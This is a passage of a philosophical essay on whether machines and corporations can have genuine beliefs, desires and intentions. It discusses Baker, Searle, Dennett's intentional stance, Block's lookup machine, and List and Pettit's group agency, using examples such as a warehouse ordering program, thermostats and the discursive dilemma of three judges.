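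Baker treats the premise about agents as a definition. She supports the premise about intentions with the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda's view that intending to do something is being disposed to think, and endorse, a thought such as "I shall do it". The "I" matters because people can think about themselves without realising it, as Oedipus does when he orders a search for the killer of Laius, not knowing that he is the killer.

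Baker gives a longer example of her own. J. Johnson, a New York millionaire, loses his memory after a kidnapping and ends up on a sheep farm in Vermont. He reads in the newspaper about the missing J. Johnson and believes that J. Johnson is rich, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the Vermont lottery, and at about the same time reads that J. Johnson's businesses have collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is rich and that J. Johnson is a pauper. Baker concludes that thinking about oneself as "I" is different from thinking about a person who happens to be oneself. If Jones intends to go home, he has to think of the person going home as "I".

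Baker argues that a machine can't think of itself as "I", because its program would need rules for getting from facts about a certain individual to thoughts about oneself, and there are no such rules. Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he had killed Laius. She also argues that computers can make a kind of mistake that people can't. A woman who complains of heartburn may be having a heart attack, but she can't be wrong about whose chest it is. A computer could answer correctly whenever a question used its name, but answer as if it were some other computer whenever the reply called for "I". Baker thinks this shows that "I" is just one more name to the machine.

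The point about Oedipus doesn't show that people differ from machines. If no rules lead from other facts to a first-person perspective, then people must get theirs in some other way, and perhaps a machine could too. We can also imagine a machine in something like J. Johnson's position. Suppose the warehouse has a fleet of robot trolleys and sends each one a list of those with low batteries. Trolley 7 could store the information that trolley 7 needs charging and carry on working, because nothing connects the label "trolley 7" with the part of the program that steers its own wheels. Once the engineers add the connection, it heads for the charger. So a trolley can have information about itself without using it as information about itself. Baker could reply that this is still a long way from self-consciousness, which is what she meant by a first-person perspective.

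In *Machine Intentions*, the philosopher Don Berkich (2018) thinks that intending doesn't require self-consciousness. He replaces Castañeda's account with Davidson's, which requires a pro attitude and a belief that cause the action in the right way. On Davidson's account, the agent must believe that it will achieve one thing by doing another. Berkich argues that to have this belief, the agent only needs some way of representing itself, which needn't be a thought with "I" in it. He imagines a caveman called Thog, who would probably die if he had to endorse the thought "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger.

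Thog isn't much of a problem for Castañeda, since someone can be disposed to think a thought without stopping to think it. Dogs are a better example. Baker accepts that dogs do things intentionally, in a sense, even though she thinks they can't entertain thoughts like "I shall do it". She denies them only full-fledged agency. But if dogs can act intentionally without such thoughts, the lack of them can't establish her conclusion that machines never do anything intentionally. According to Berkich, Baker's later work grants simple agents a rudimentary first-person perspective. A dog that wants its bone, and digs where it buried it, has this perspective although it has no concept of itself. Baker reserves a more robust perspective for persons.

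Berkich also says the 1981 argument relies on an outdated picture of programming, in which a machine has only the information a programmer gave it. His main example is the pair of Mars rovers, Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control chose their destinations, but the rovers mapped the ground themselves, compared possible routes for slopes and obstacles, and picked one. This doesn't really answer Baker. Her worry was how a machine could get from facts about a certain rover to thoughts about itself, and that problem arises whether a programmer or the machine collects the facts.

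His appeal to Davidson is more successful, but Davidson took the agent's beliefs and desires for granted. Berkich calls what the rovers do intention-formation of the crudest sort, and says that showing computation can produce beliefs and desires would take further argument. Baker had set that issue aside by granting that computers could have thoughts.

### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

Some philosophers think that all aboutness comes ultimately from conscious experience, a view known as phenomenal intentionality. Perception shows the view's appeal most clearly. When you see a car, it looks a certain shape and colour from where you are standing. Your experience is about the car without anyone having to interpret it, whereas a map or a sentence needs people to give it a meaning. So conscious experience seems a plausible original source of meaning.

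Beliefs are harder to fit into this view, because at any moment people are unaware of nearly all of theirs. It would be absurd to say that a belief exists only while someone is conscious of it. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris still believes it while cooking dinner or in dreamless sleep. Philosophers call beliefs like this standing beliefs. People may also have desires and hatreds repressed so deeply that they can't become aware of them.

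Searle agrees, and defends a weaker claim that he calls the connection principle: an unconscious belief or desire must be the sort of state that could be conscious. He argues from the fact that people want and believe things only under certain descriptions. A man who knows no chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, and the same must be true of his unconscious desires. His behaviour doesn't make this true, because anything he does to get water also gets him H2O. Asking him which he wants doesn't settle it either, since we would have to know what he means by the words. And facts about his nerve cells, described simply as nerve cells, don't amount to wanting one and not the other.

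Yet when the man is in a dreamless sleep, nothing is happening in his head except the activity of nerve cells. Searle thinks the sleeping man's desire can be for water, under that description, only because his brain can cause conscious thoughts of wanting water. He compares this with calling a chemical a poison, which describes what it can do. A desire can still be there when repression or brain damage keeps it from becoming conscious, just as poison is still poison in a sealed bottle. By contrast, the insulation around nerve fibres isn't an unconscious mental state, even if people couldn't think without it, because it isn't the sort of thing that could become a thought. For the same reason, the warehouse program's late mark wouldn't be a mental state either, unless the computer can be conscious.

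So standing beliefs don't refute Searle, but they make his position more awkward, because he now says that a belief can consist entirely of the capacity of some nerve cells to produce something else. If a capacity is enough, why must it be a capacity to produce conscious thoughts rather than inferences and actions? Searle himself notes the irony that philosophers originally explained mental states as dispositions in order to avoid talking about consciousness.

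Searle has to answer that inferences and actions could never make the difference between wanting water and wanting H2O, but it is hard to be sure of that. The man who knows no chemistry will turn down a bottle labelled "H2O" and drink from one labelled "water", and he will make different inferences from the two labels. Someone who thinks beliefs and desires are functional states will say that wanting one and not the other consists entirely of enough differences of this kind, together with the internal states behind them. Searle says that the description must also matter from the agent's own point of view. But if having a point of view already means being conscious, he has assumed the connection he was trying to prove.

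Thirst is also a convenient example for Searle because it is a feeling. It is much less obvious that wanting a pension, or believing that Denver is the capital of Colorado, involves any particular feeling. Searle notes that, for this reason, many functionalists think they can explain belief and desire without consciousness, which they admit they can't explain.

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, ask separately whether AI systems might soon be conscious and whether they might soon have "robust agency", which certain kinds of planning, reasoning and choosing actions may be enough to produce. They don't try to refute Searle, and they claim only that each is a realistic possibility. If Searle is right, the second possibility depends on the first, because a system that couldn't be conscious would plan only in a figurative sense, as when we call a lawn thirsty.

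### Companies that act on principle

Kendy Hess uses firms to argue that an agent doesn't need consciousness. *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) accepts that firms aren't conscious but argues that they could still be moral agents by Kant's unusually demanding standards. According to Hess, a firm can give itself principles that everyone could follow, act on them, and treat human beings as ends in themselves. If this is right, firms can act for reasons, since acting on a principle is one way of doing that.

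Suppose the warehouse firm adopts a rule against buying from suppliers that cheat their workers. A few years later, it turns down the cheapest supplier because of this rule. The current directors would all have liked to save the money, and the people who wrote the rule have retired. It seems natural to say that the firm had a reason for its decision that wasn't any director's personal reason. We can say this without supposing that the firm felt disapproval.

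Velasquez would say that this is as-if intentionality again. He never denied that a company could behave like a person with principles, so a very impressive example won't change his mind. But the example does make it harder to say what is missing. The rule excludes some options, explains the decision, and gives critics something to argue with, which is most of what we expect from a reason.

One could answer that the rule does these things only because conscious people understand it. The buyers have to know what cheating is and recognise it when they see it. This is a good answer for ordinary firms, though it requires only the staff to be conscious, not the firm itself. It also means that we can't learn much about Robotron from Hess's companies, because Robotron has no conscious staff unless its machines are conscious.

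### Whether Werhane needs consciousness

If beliefs and desires require consciousness, that would explain why the weak reading of Werhane's objection is right. An organisation chart and a pattern of behaviour don't guarantee consciousness, so they wouldn't guarantee beliefs and desires either. The requirement would also give Werhane a reason to doubt that Robotron has beliefs without simply assuming that computers have none, as her example does. But the weak reading doesn't depend on consciousness in particular, because it would also follow from any other view on which beliefs take more than structure and behaviour, such as the view that they need the right kind of internal states.

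The strong reading, that neither Robotron nor any ordinary corporation has beliefs or desires, needs much more support. Even if Searle is right about beliefs, Werhane still has to show that Robotron couldn't be conscious. Searle argues that running a program isn't enough, which leaves open whether some computers might have the relevant powers of a brain for other reasons, and Werhane's example doesn't describe how Robotron's machines work inside. Searle was quite confident that the computer on his desk was unconscious, but he said that neither he nor anyone else could prove it.

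Ordinary corporations are an easier case for Werhane, because few people think that a firm has a conscious mind in addition to the minds of its staff. If having beliefs requires a conscious mind, a firm without one has no beliefs of its own, whatever its directors believe. This objection to French is stronger than anything in the Robotron example, but it is Velasquez's, and it depends on the claim that belief requires consciousness. Searle's argument for that claim isn't strong enough to settle the matter.

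Werhane also doesn't need to defend this view if she only wants to show that intentions don't make something a moral person. She can grant that Robotron has beliefs, desires and even consciousness, since Donaldson's cat presumably has all three without being a moral person.

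## The view that predictable rational behaviour is enough

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett came to hold that if we can reliably predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires, then it has those beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. On this view, there is no further fact about whether it really has them. Dennett thus rejected the view, held by both Searle and Velasquez, that a machine or a company could behave exactly as if it wanted something without wanting it. He made a more modest claim in his first paper on the subject.

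### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. One way, in principle, is to use physics and the state of every component to trace the effects of each input through the machine until it prints a move. Dennett calls this the physical stance. Nobody could actually do the calculation for a chess computer, and people mostly use this stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a flooded computer won't work.

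When we take the design stance, we predict what a thing will do from what its parts are supposed to do, whatever they are made of. We can predict that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin without knowing anything about the metal, provided the typewriter isn't broken. Someone with a copy of the chess program could follow its instructions to work out the computer's move. But by 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

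The player can still predict the computer's move by asking what the best move would be, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. The player assumes that the computer has certain goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and certain information, such as where the pieces are and perhaps that its opponent can't see four moves ahead. The player then expects the computer to make the most rational move given those goals and that information. Dennett remarks that anyone may refuse to adopt this stance towards the computer "and accept its checkmates". The predictions are risky, because they fail if the machine breaks down and also if the program has a weakness. But they came true often enough to be useful, and no other kind was practical.

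Dennett thinks it is a small step from here to calling the computer's information its beliefs and its goals its desires. But he points out that an intentional system, as he defines it, needn't really have beliefs or desires. A player who prefers to speak of an information store and goal specifications will make the same predictions, so he sees no point in worrying about which words to use. He also says that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict its behaviour, and that people choose a stance for practical reasons.

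The 1971 paper sets aside Werhane's question about real beliefs and desires. It also makes being an intentional system depend awkwardly on the observer, as Wilson (1984) points out in *Functionalism and Moral Personhood*. A robber who wants to keep you from interfering may adopt the physical stance and tie you up. The robber then sees you as just an object to secure, but you still believe that a robbery is going on. Wilson was criticising Dennett's account of which beings deserve moral treatment, but the example is just as awkward for an account of belief.

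### When a pattern is real

Twenty years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) did say that beliefs are real, and compared them to centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity is a mathematical point, so you can't find it by taking the object apart, but physicists need it to describe real forces. Dennett contrasts it with the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but no use to anyone. He thinks beliefs are like centres of gravity because they help us describe something real, a pattern in what people do.

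Dennett borrows an idea from the mathematics of randomness to say when a pattern is really there. You can always send someone a picture made of 900 black or white dots by listing the dots one at a time, which takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of black and white bars with a few stray dots, you can send a much shorter message that describes the bars and lists the exceptions. If the dots are random, no message will be shorter than the full list. Dennett proposes that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". This deals with Wilson's robber, since a pattern in your behaviour doesn't disappear when someone stops paying attention to it.

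His main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is played on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off or stays off. Under these rules, a group of five cells called a glider seems to crawl diagonally across the grid, and people have shown how to combine gliders and other shapes into a working computer. The computer would need about ten trillion cells, and if each were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across.

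Such a computer could play chess against itself. Someone could predict what it will do by applying the rule to trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by working out White's best move. The second method is much quicker, but it can fail if the chess program is imperfect or stray cells drift in and wreck the machine. Dennett says that predicting people is similar. If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict that they will duck, but you could never work it out by tracing the light from the brick to their eyes and the signals along their nerves.

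Other philosophers accept that attributing beliefs helps predict behaviour but disagree about why. Jerry Fodor thought it works because sentence-like structures in the brain match the beliefs we attribute. Dennett thinks the pattern could instead result from many small processes, none of which resembles a belief. Natural selection gives birds well-designed wings although no bird contains the principles of aerodynamics, and it might likewise produce creatures that mostly act reasonably without belief-like structures in their brains.

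Suppose Brown and Jones each predict Ella's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to her, and their accounts mostly agree. Each is sometimes wrong, for example about whether Ella will order the steak or the lobster. On Dennett's view, if both do well over the years and neither can find a way to improve, no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believes. He accepts this even if they disagree about whether she will kill herself. Many people will find that hard to believe, because Ella presumably knows whether she wants to die. But Dennett needs to say something like it, since a hidden fact that decided between Brown and Jones would be just the sort of fact that Werhane says is missing from machines.

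### Weaver's defence of French

William Weaver applied Dennett's ideas to companies in 1998. He thought French's argument relied on corporations being intentional systems, with beliefs and desires as humans have them, but that French had not developed this part. Weaver analysed what an intentional system is and argued that corporations are intentional actors, indistinguishable from human beings in many important ways.

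Dennett's account helps French with the case of the bribed directors, whose vote fits the firm's policy only by accident. On this account, one vote that fits the policy proves little. We have to see whether ascribing a desire to the firm keeps giving us good predictions. If we can predict that the firm will switch to cheaper packaging, close its canteen and refuse an expensive lease, whoever is on the board, then its desire to cut costs is a real pattern.

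Dennett also thinks that such a pattern is a real cause. He imagines a restaurant that puts up an English sign reading "Free Lunch", and asks how big a crowd it would draw in New York and in Tokyo. To predict this, we need to know what people will believe when they see the sign, and its meaning matters more than the colour of the letters. If beliefs about lunch can cause a crowd in this sense, a firm's desire to cut costs can cause it to replace a clerk.

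On Dennett's account, Robotron would really want things if its behaviour were rich enough, which also defeats the weak reading of Werhane's objection. But the account isn't enough to support French's conclusion about moral personhood. Dennett wrote in 1971 that it's much easier to decide whether a machine is an intentional system than whether it is conscious or morally responsible.

### Thermostats

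A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets colder than 20 degrees. We could predict its behaviour almost perfectly by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is too cold. So if successful prediction is enough, thermostats have beliefs, which seems absurd. Wilson complained that Dennett's test was too liberal in this way. He noted that Dennett had allowed plants to be intentional systems, and quoted Richard Rorty's remark that with some imagination we could treat "any chunk of the universe" the same way.

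Dennett's 1971 paper suggests one reason to deny that thermostats have beliefs. It says that the intentional stance is useful when we doubt that we could predict behaviour from the design or physical stance. We have no such doubt about a thermostat, because anyone can learn the one rule it follows, so talking about its desires adds nothing. But if this were why thermostats have no beliefs, whether something had beliefs would depend on how much others knew about it. Martians who understood our brains as well as we understand thermostats could truthfully say that we have no beliefs.

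The 1991 account avoids that result but makes it harder to exclude the thermostat. A pattern's description only has to be shorter than the full list of details, and "it wants the room to be at 20 degrees" is far shorter than a list of what every atom in the thermostat is doing. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short computer program should be able to do the interpreting. This seems to exclude Rorty's chunks of the universe. We could perhaps interpret the jostling atoms in a rock as a game of chess, but only with an enormous program that supplied the game itself. The test doesn't obviously exclude thermostats, though, because they're very easy to interpret.

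I think the best reply is to accept that there is a scale, with thermostats at or near the bottom. A thermostat's "belief" that the room is cold can lead to only one action. A person who believes the same thing might put on a jumper, ring the landlord, go to a café, or do nothing because they are trying to save money. The belief helps us predict these actions only when combined with many other beliefs and desires.

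A mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another is a borderline case of belief. On this view, asking exactly where belief begins is like asking how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

### Stich and the Martian puppets

Stephen Stich raised a different worry in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (first published in 1981 and reprinted as Stich 2011), most of which is about the assumption that believers are rational. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat. But a perfectly rational being can't be bad at sums, so if having beliefs meant being perfectly rational, this ordinary explanation would make no sense.

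Dennett can reply that we should treat people as rational except for certain weaknesses, a version Stich prefers to the strict one. The 1991 paper also allows for patterns with a good deal of noise. But the boy will probably make similar mistakes tomorrow, so they aren't just noise. To predict them, we have to consider how he does arithmetic as well as what it would be rational for him to do.

Stich also objects that Dennett turns beliefs into "mere computational conveniences" that needn't correspond to anything interesting in the head. He suspects that this doesn't fit with our idea of ourselves as moral agents. He admits that he can't offer much of an argument, but he thinks Dennett shares the intuition. Dennett had conceded that some discoveries could upset our view of who has beliefs, such as the discovery that some "people" were organic puppets that Martians controlled remotely. Stich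 asks why this should matter to Dennett, since the puppets would be as predictable as ever.

Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" answers fairly well the general charge that attributing beliefs and desires is merely convenient. Convenience doesn't make a prediction come true. Many people find astrology convenient, but Dennett observes that nobody has got rich by betting on its patterns, only by selling them to others.

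The puppets are more difficult, because the pattern in their behaviour is real. Dennett's best answer may be that the beliefs belong to the Martians. If a Martian learns that a bridge is closed, the puppet will take another road, although it has seen and heard nothing about the closure, so we predict its behaviour better by keeping track of what the Martian knows. This is plausible, but it means that we can't always tell whose beliefs explain a thing's behaviour by watching it. We may also have to find out what is controlling it.

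### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block designed an imaginary machine to show that behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in separate rooms. Block imagines an hour-long test for which programmers have listed every possible conversation in which one side's messages are sensible, and stored the list in the machine. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. It would pass the test, but Block concludes that it has no intelligence. It also seems to have no beliefs, since it would say that Paris is in France only because those words came next in the stored conversation.

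Nobody could build this machine. Even if the judge had only a thousand things to choose from at each turn, and took just thirty turns, there would be 10<sup>90</sup> possible sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block replies, in a passage quoted in the course notes *The Mind as Computer 1*, that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. *The Mind as Computer 1* objects that any such finite machine would eventually be exposed, because the judge could keep talking after the hour was up. But Block could imagine a longer list, and people's conversations are also limited by their lifespans.

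Some philosophers would call such a machine intelligent. Block describes a similar response to a case in which a friend's head turns out to contain a crowd of tiny people who run the body. Its defenders say they would still consider the friend intelligent, because what goes on inside is irrelevant if it makes no difference to what the friend does or would do. They may be right about the friend, but it is much harder to say that a list is intelligent.

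Dennett could instead treat the machine like the Martian puppets and say that its answers reveal the intelligence of the programmers, who had to think of every reply in advance. This seems right, but in 1971 he said that we can treat chess computers as intentional systems whatever their origin. If the origin of the answers, or the way the machine produces them, can show that it has no beliefs, then predictable behaviour isn't enough. It may still be excellent evidence of beliefs, because no real machine could store the whole list of replies, so anything that passes a long and varied test must be doing more than looking up replies.

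### Why Werhane uses the same term

Werhane (2015), in *Corporate Moral Agency and the Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, also calls firms intentional systems, but adds that our ascribing intentions to them isn't enough to make them moral agents. This is consistent with Dennett's original definition. Unlike Dennett, she thinks there is a further question, which is where the firm's behaviour comes from, and she answers that other people control it.

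That makes a firm sound like one of the Martian puppets, and some firms are like that. If a woman owns and runs a small shop, we predict what the shop will do by finding out what she wants. But a large firm may go on cutting costs in the same way after every director has left, and someone who knows its policies may predict its next decision better than someone who knows the new directors. Dennett's reason for saying that the beliefs belong to the Martians would then be a reason for saying that the desire to cut costs belongs to the firm. Werhane can reply that the directors still make every decision. But this shows that the firm depends on them, and Dennett never said that a believer must be independent of its parts.

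### The warehouse program

The intentional stance works well for the warehouse staff, who have never seen the code, but the designers don't need it because they know the few rules the program follows. By the 1991 test, the pattern is there for both groups, but it is very simple, and the program is much more like the thermostat than the clerk it replaced.

One of Dennett's examples suggests how to find out whether there is more to it. Suppose a mouse has learned to take four steps and press a bar for food, and someone moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a series of movements, it would take four steps and poke its nose into the air. We expect it to take a fifth step, because we think it wants the food. The staff could run a similar test by disconnecting the program from its suppliers' ordering systems. If it just sends the same order again and again, we can predict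 what it will do from its rules, and we expect too much if we assume it wants full shelves. A more capable program might email the supplier, borrow stock from another warehouse, or ask the manager to make a phone call. If it kept finding new ways to fill the shelves, including ways its designers hadn't thought of, Dennett would say that it wanted them full and that there was nothing else to find out about whether it did.

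## The view that the right internal states are enough

Unlike Dennett, many philosophers would want to know how the program works before deciding whether it has beliefs. Block's machine, which only looks up stored replies, seems to have none however well it converses, so what produces the behaviour appears to matter. Someone can accept this without agreeing with Searle that beliefs must be able to become conscious. Functionalists hold that a belief is an internal state defined by its causes and effects. Evidence produces it, and it combines with desires and other beliefs to produce action. On this view, it makes no difference whether neurons, circuits or people carry out the process.

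Christian List, who thinks that firms are literally agents, developed a version of this view with the philosopher Philip Pettit in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates their conditions and applies them to machines. An intentional agent must have:

1. representational states, which encode its "beliefs" about how things are;
2. motivational states, which encode its "desires" or "goals" about how it would like things to be;
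3. a capacity to act on its environment on the basis of these states, in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

For example, someone wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes there to get it. The conditions don't mention consciousness, and List thinks moral agency takes more than meeting them. The warehouse program seems to meet all three, with its late mark, target level and orders, but a thermostat seems to meet them too.

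List agrees with Dennett that we should take notice when we can successfully interpret something as an agent, but treats this only as evidence that the thing meets the conditions for agency. The evidence is weaker if we can explain the behaviour in some other way. List argues that if we can't make sense of what something does without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional justification for believing that it is one, just as physicists are justified in believing in electromagnetic fields. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational pursuers of profit, and political scientists modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. Treating the pedestrians on a street as a single agent doesn't help to explain what they do. Even workers on strike needn't form a single agent, since we can explain the strike by what each of them wants.

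A sceptic will say that economists are only using shorthand for what managers and shareholders want. List and Pettit base their main reply on a puzzle about voting.

### Three judges

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, takes the puzzle from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if the defendant's negligence caused the injury and the defendant had a duty of care towards the injured person. The judges vote as follows:

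| | Did the negligence cause the injury? | Was there a duty of care? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. A and B each think that one of the two conditions is missing, so both reject liability. If the court counts the votes in the last column, the defendant wins by two to one. If it counts the votes on each condition and derives the verdict from those results, both conditions pass by two to one and the defendant loses. This happens because a different majority supports each condition, and only C belongs to both majorities.

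If the court adopted the majority view on all three questions, it would hold that both conditions are met, that the defendant is liable if they are, and that the defendant isn't liable. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' views on every question, or make sure its own views are consistent, but it can't be certain of doing both.

Groups that never vote on several questions at once can run into the same problem over time. In Pettit's example, a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it considers whether to spend more on everything else. A majority may well say yes, although no member holds all three views. Pettit thinks a party that worked like this would be ridiculed and couldn't effectively pursue any purpose, because its policies would conflict. It could sometimes drop an earlier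 commitment instead, but nobody would take it seriously if it always did. So a group with a purpose must often let its past judgments decide what it thinks now, even when most of its members would vote the other way.

A group may even have to accept a conclusion that all its members reject. Pettit imagines three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree to do this only if the danger is serious, the protection would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so all three workers oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has a two-to-one majority, so if the group decides by voting on each claim, it will conclude that it should make the sacrifice.

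### Outcomes of what people think

The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that when we say the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws, we just mean that all or most industrial workers are. The workers' vote is a good counterexample to this as a general account of what groups think. The group judges in favour of the sacrifice although none of its members does, so its judgment can't be a summary of theirs.

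List and Pettit still accept that everything the members contribute, together with the rules for combining it, determines the group's attitudes. Philosophers say that the group's attitudes supervene on the members'. But List and Pettit deny that the group's view on a question depends only on the members' views on that same question. Suppose Judge A changes one vote and denies that the negligence caused the injury. The last column of the table stays the same, but a court that votes on the conditions now finds for the defendant.

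Werhane claims that a corporation's "intentions" are outcomes of what human agents intend and do. List and Pettit can accept this but reject the suggestion, made by the quotation marks, that these are not real intentions. An outcome of people's intentions may be very different from any of those intentions, and if the group then acts on it consistently for years, List and Pettit see no reason to deny that it is the group's intention.

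However, a result that no member accepts isn't necessarily something the group believes. If three friends guess that a jar holds 100, 200 and 600 sweets, the average is 300, which none of them believes. It would be odd to conclude that the group is a fourth believer. So the voting examples alone can't show that groups have minds.

Pettit also argues that a well-organised group does what a believer does. If it gets evidence against a claim it has accepted, it tends to drop the claim. If it accepts one claim and accepts that a second follows, it tends to accept the second or give up something it had already accepted. It acts on the results and continues to do so over time, whereas the friends do nothing with their average. Pettit admits that such a group is an unusual subject. It has no perception or memory apart from its members', it accepts or rejects claims without degrees of confidence,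 and it has views only on matters connected with its purpose. But Pettit thinks that once something functions as a believer in these ways, anyone who denies that it is one needs to give a reason.

Kirk Ludwig resists the conclusion in *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017). Believers in corporate minds often point out that a corporation seems to have aims that differ from those of the people who pass through it. Ludwig explains the talk of corporate agency in terms of roles that people collectively accept. A piece of paper is a banknote because people accept it as one, and someone is a director for a similar reason. But a banknote doesn't have to act to serve as money, whereas a director fills the role partly through intentional actions. We can then explain, without adding a corporate mind, why the structure outlasts each director.

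An account like this can also cover the example of the judges. "The court found the defendant liable" would mean that three people voted in their role as judges, and that everyone concerned accepts a rule for turning such votes into a verdict. It needn't imply that most of the judges think the defendant is liable, or that anything else thinks so.

Strategic voting gives the sceptic another argument. If the court votes on the conditions, Judge A can save the defendant by pretending to doubt that the negligence caused the injury. We would then need to know Judge A's motive to understand the verdict, and we would miss it if we thought of the court as a single agent weighing evidence. Moen (2023) takes the sceptical side in *Groups as fictional agents*, treating group agency as a fiction.

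Functionalists have a fairly good reply to Ludwig: a group's belief could consist of people following rules, just as a person's belief could consist of the activity of nerve cells, so the two explanations needn't compete. But nerve cells don't know what the person believes, while a court is consistent largely because its judges notice contradictions and want to avoid them. The more the judges' own thoughts explain, the less is left for the court's thoughts to explain. List's argument from explanation therefore works best for large organisations that no member fully understands, and rather badly for three judges in a room.

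### Machines without members

List suggests thinking of group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with people as the hardware. A robot runs on electronics, an animal on biology and a company on social organisation, and all of them could be agents if their internal states function in the right way. On this view, it was quite reasonable for Werhane to use a computer company to make a point about ordinary companies, although List draws the opposite lesson from the comparison.

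Ludwig's reply doesn't carry over to machines. He can explain a company's apparent beliefs by pointing to the people now acting in its name, but there may be nobody like that inside a computer. A company consists of people, and what it thinks supervenes on what they contribute. A machine's designers aren't part of it, and at most they cause it to have the states it has. If the people who wrote the warehouse program all changed their minds about how much stock a warehouse should keep, the program would go on ordering as before.

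Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, uses Davidson's view that reasons are causes to explain how a computer could act for reasons of its own. Suppose a computer kills a man called Jones. It has stored the information that Jones is standing at certain coordinates and the goal that Jones is to be killed, and these states together cause it to use lethal force. Powers thinks we would be tempted to say that the computer acted. We wouldn't say this if an electrical surge had flipped some switches and set off the same movements. The behaviour is the same, so on Powers's account the difference lies in its cause.

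Powers distinguishes external from internal intentional states. Sentences, maps and messages on a screen are external. The design of a shovel also counts as external, in a broad sense, because its handle reflects facts about human hands. Everyone agrees that computers can produce external states. Powers thinks they could also have internal ones, which would depend on the hardware and software without being identical to any state of either. Many philosophers think beliefs are related to brains in the same way. Powers is claiming that computers could really have such states, not recommending that we merely treat them as if they had reasons. Much of the account concerns computers that nobody had yet built.

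On Powers's account, Searle's Chinese room argument is about the wrong symbols. Searle asked whether the sentences a computer produces for its users mean anything to the computer, while Powers is interested in the states that make it act. This seems unfair to Searle, who meant his argument to cover every symbol the man in the room handles, including those that move a robot's arms.

Powers then asks what evidence could show that a computer's internal states aren't meaningful to it, and can't think of any. After all, we never observe another person's reasons directly either. But failing to find such evidence about a thermostat wouldn't be a reason to think that thermostats find anything meaningful. With other people we have some positive evidence, since they are built like us as well as behaving like us.

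The argument about consciousness has a similar weakness. Powers says that something can have content without being conscious, because a book does. But a book has only external intentionality, and Searle never denied that books can be about things without being conscious. The example doesn't settle the disputed question of whether internal states can have content without being conscious.

So Powers hasn't shown that computers can have beliefs and desires. The comparison between the stored goal and the electrical surge is still useful, because it shows what to look for if they can. We should check whether the states we want to call beliefs and desires produce the behaviour, and whether they do so because of what they represent.

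Powers's last step is less convincing. Powers defines a moral agent as anything that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a being whose treatment matters morally. By that definition, Donaldson's cat is a moral agent whenever it catches a mouse, if harm to mice matters morally. So is a toddler who bites his brother on purpose, although Powers says it would be very strange to call small children moral agents.

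### Is it too easy to qualify?

A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools, a dial set to 20 degrees, and a switch that turns on the heating when the strip bends far enough. We could call the bend a representation of the temperature and the dial setting a goal. Together they cause the thermostat to act, so it seems to meet List's conditions.

In 1971, Dennett could answer that we don't need to mention beliefs to explain a thermostat. List can't give that answer, because if interpretability is only evidence of agency, the lack of it can't be what stops the thermostat from being an agent. The thermostat must fail one of List's three conditions, and we need to know which.

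Champagne (2014), in a review of List and Pettit's book, says they don't tell us enough to decide. They call a state representational if it "plays the role of depicting the world", which Champagne calls "not really helpful" because it doesn't explain what it takes for a state to depict something. Champagne also thinks List and Pettit have no good reason to reserve agency for sophisticated groups. If we judge by successful prediction, simple groups may do just as well, and people also talk about what generation X values.

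Champagne mentions another of Block's thought experiments, in which the entire population of China carries out a computation, and finds it implausible that this would create a new thinker. Block meant the example to raise doubts about consciousness, and a functionalist about belief can share those doubts. It also matters what the computation does. If a billion people pass notes to each other and nothing else happens, they don't jointly meet the condition about acting on the environment. If the notes steer a robot that looks for water, avoids danger and learns from its mistakes, it is much less obvious that there are no beliefs or desires. Many people will still find it absurd that such a system could have them, and functionalists have to say that this intuition is wrong.

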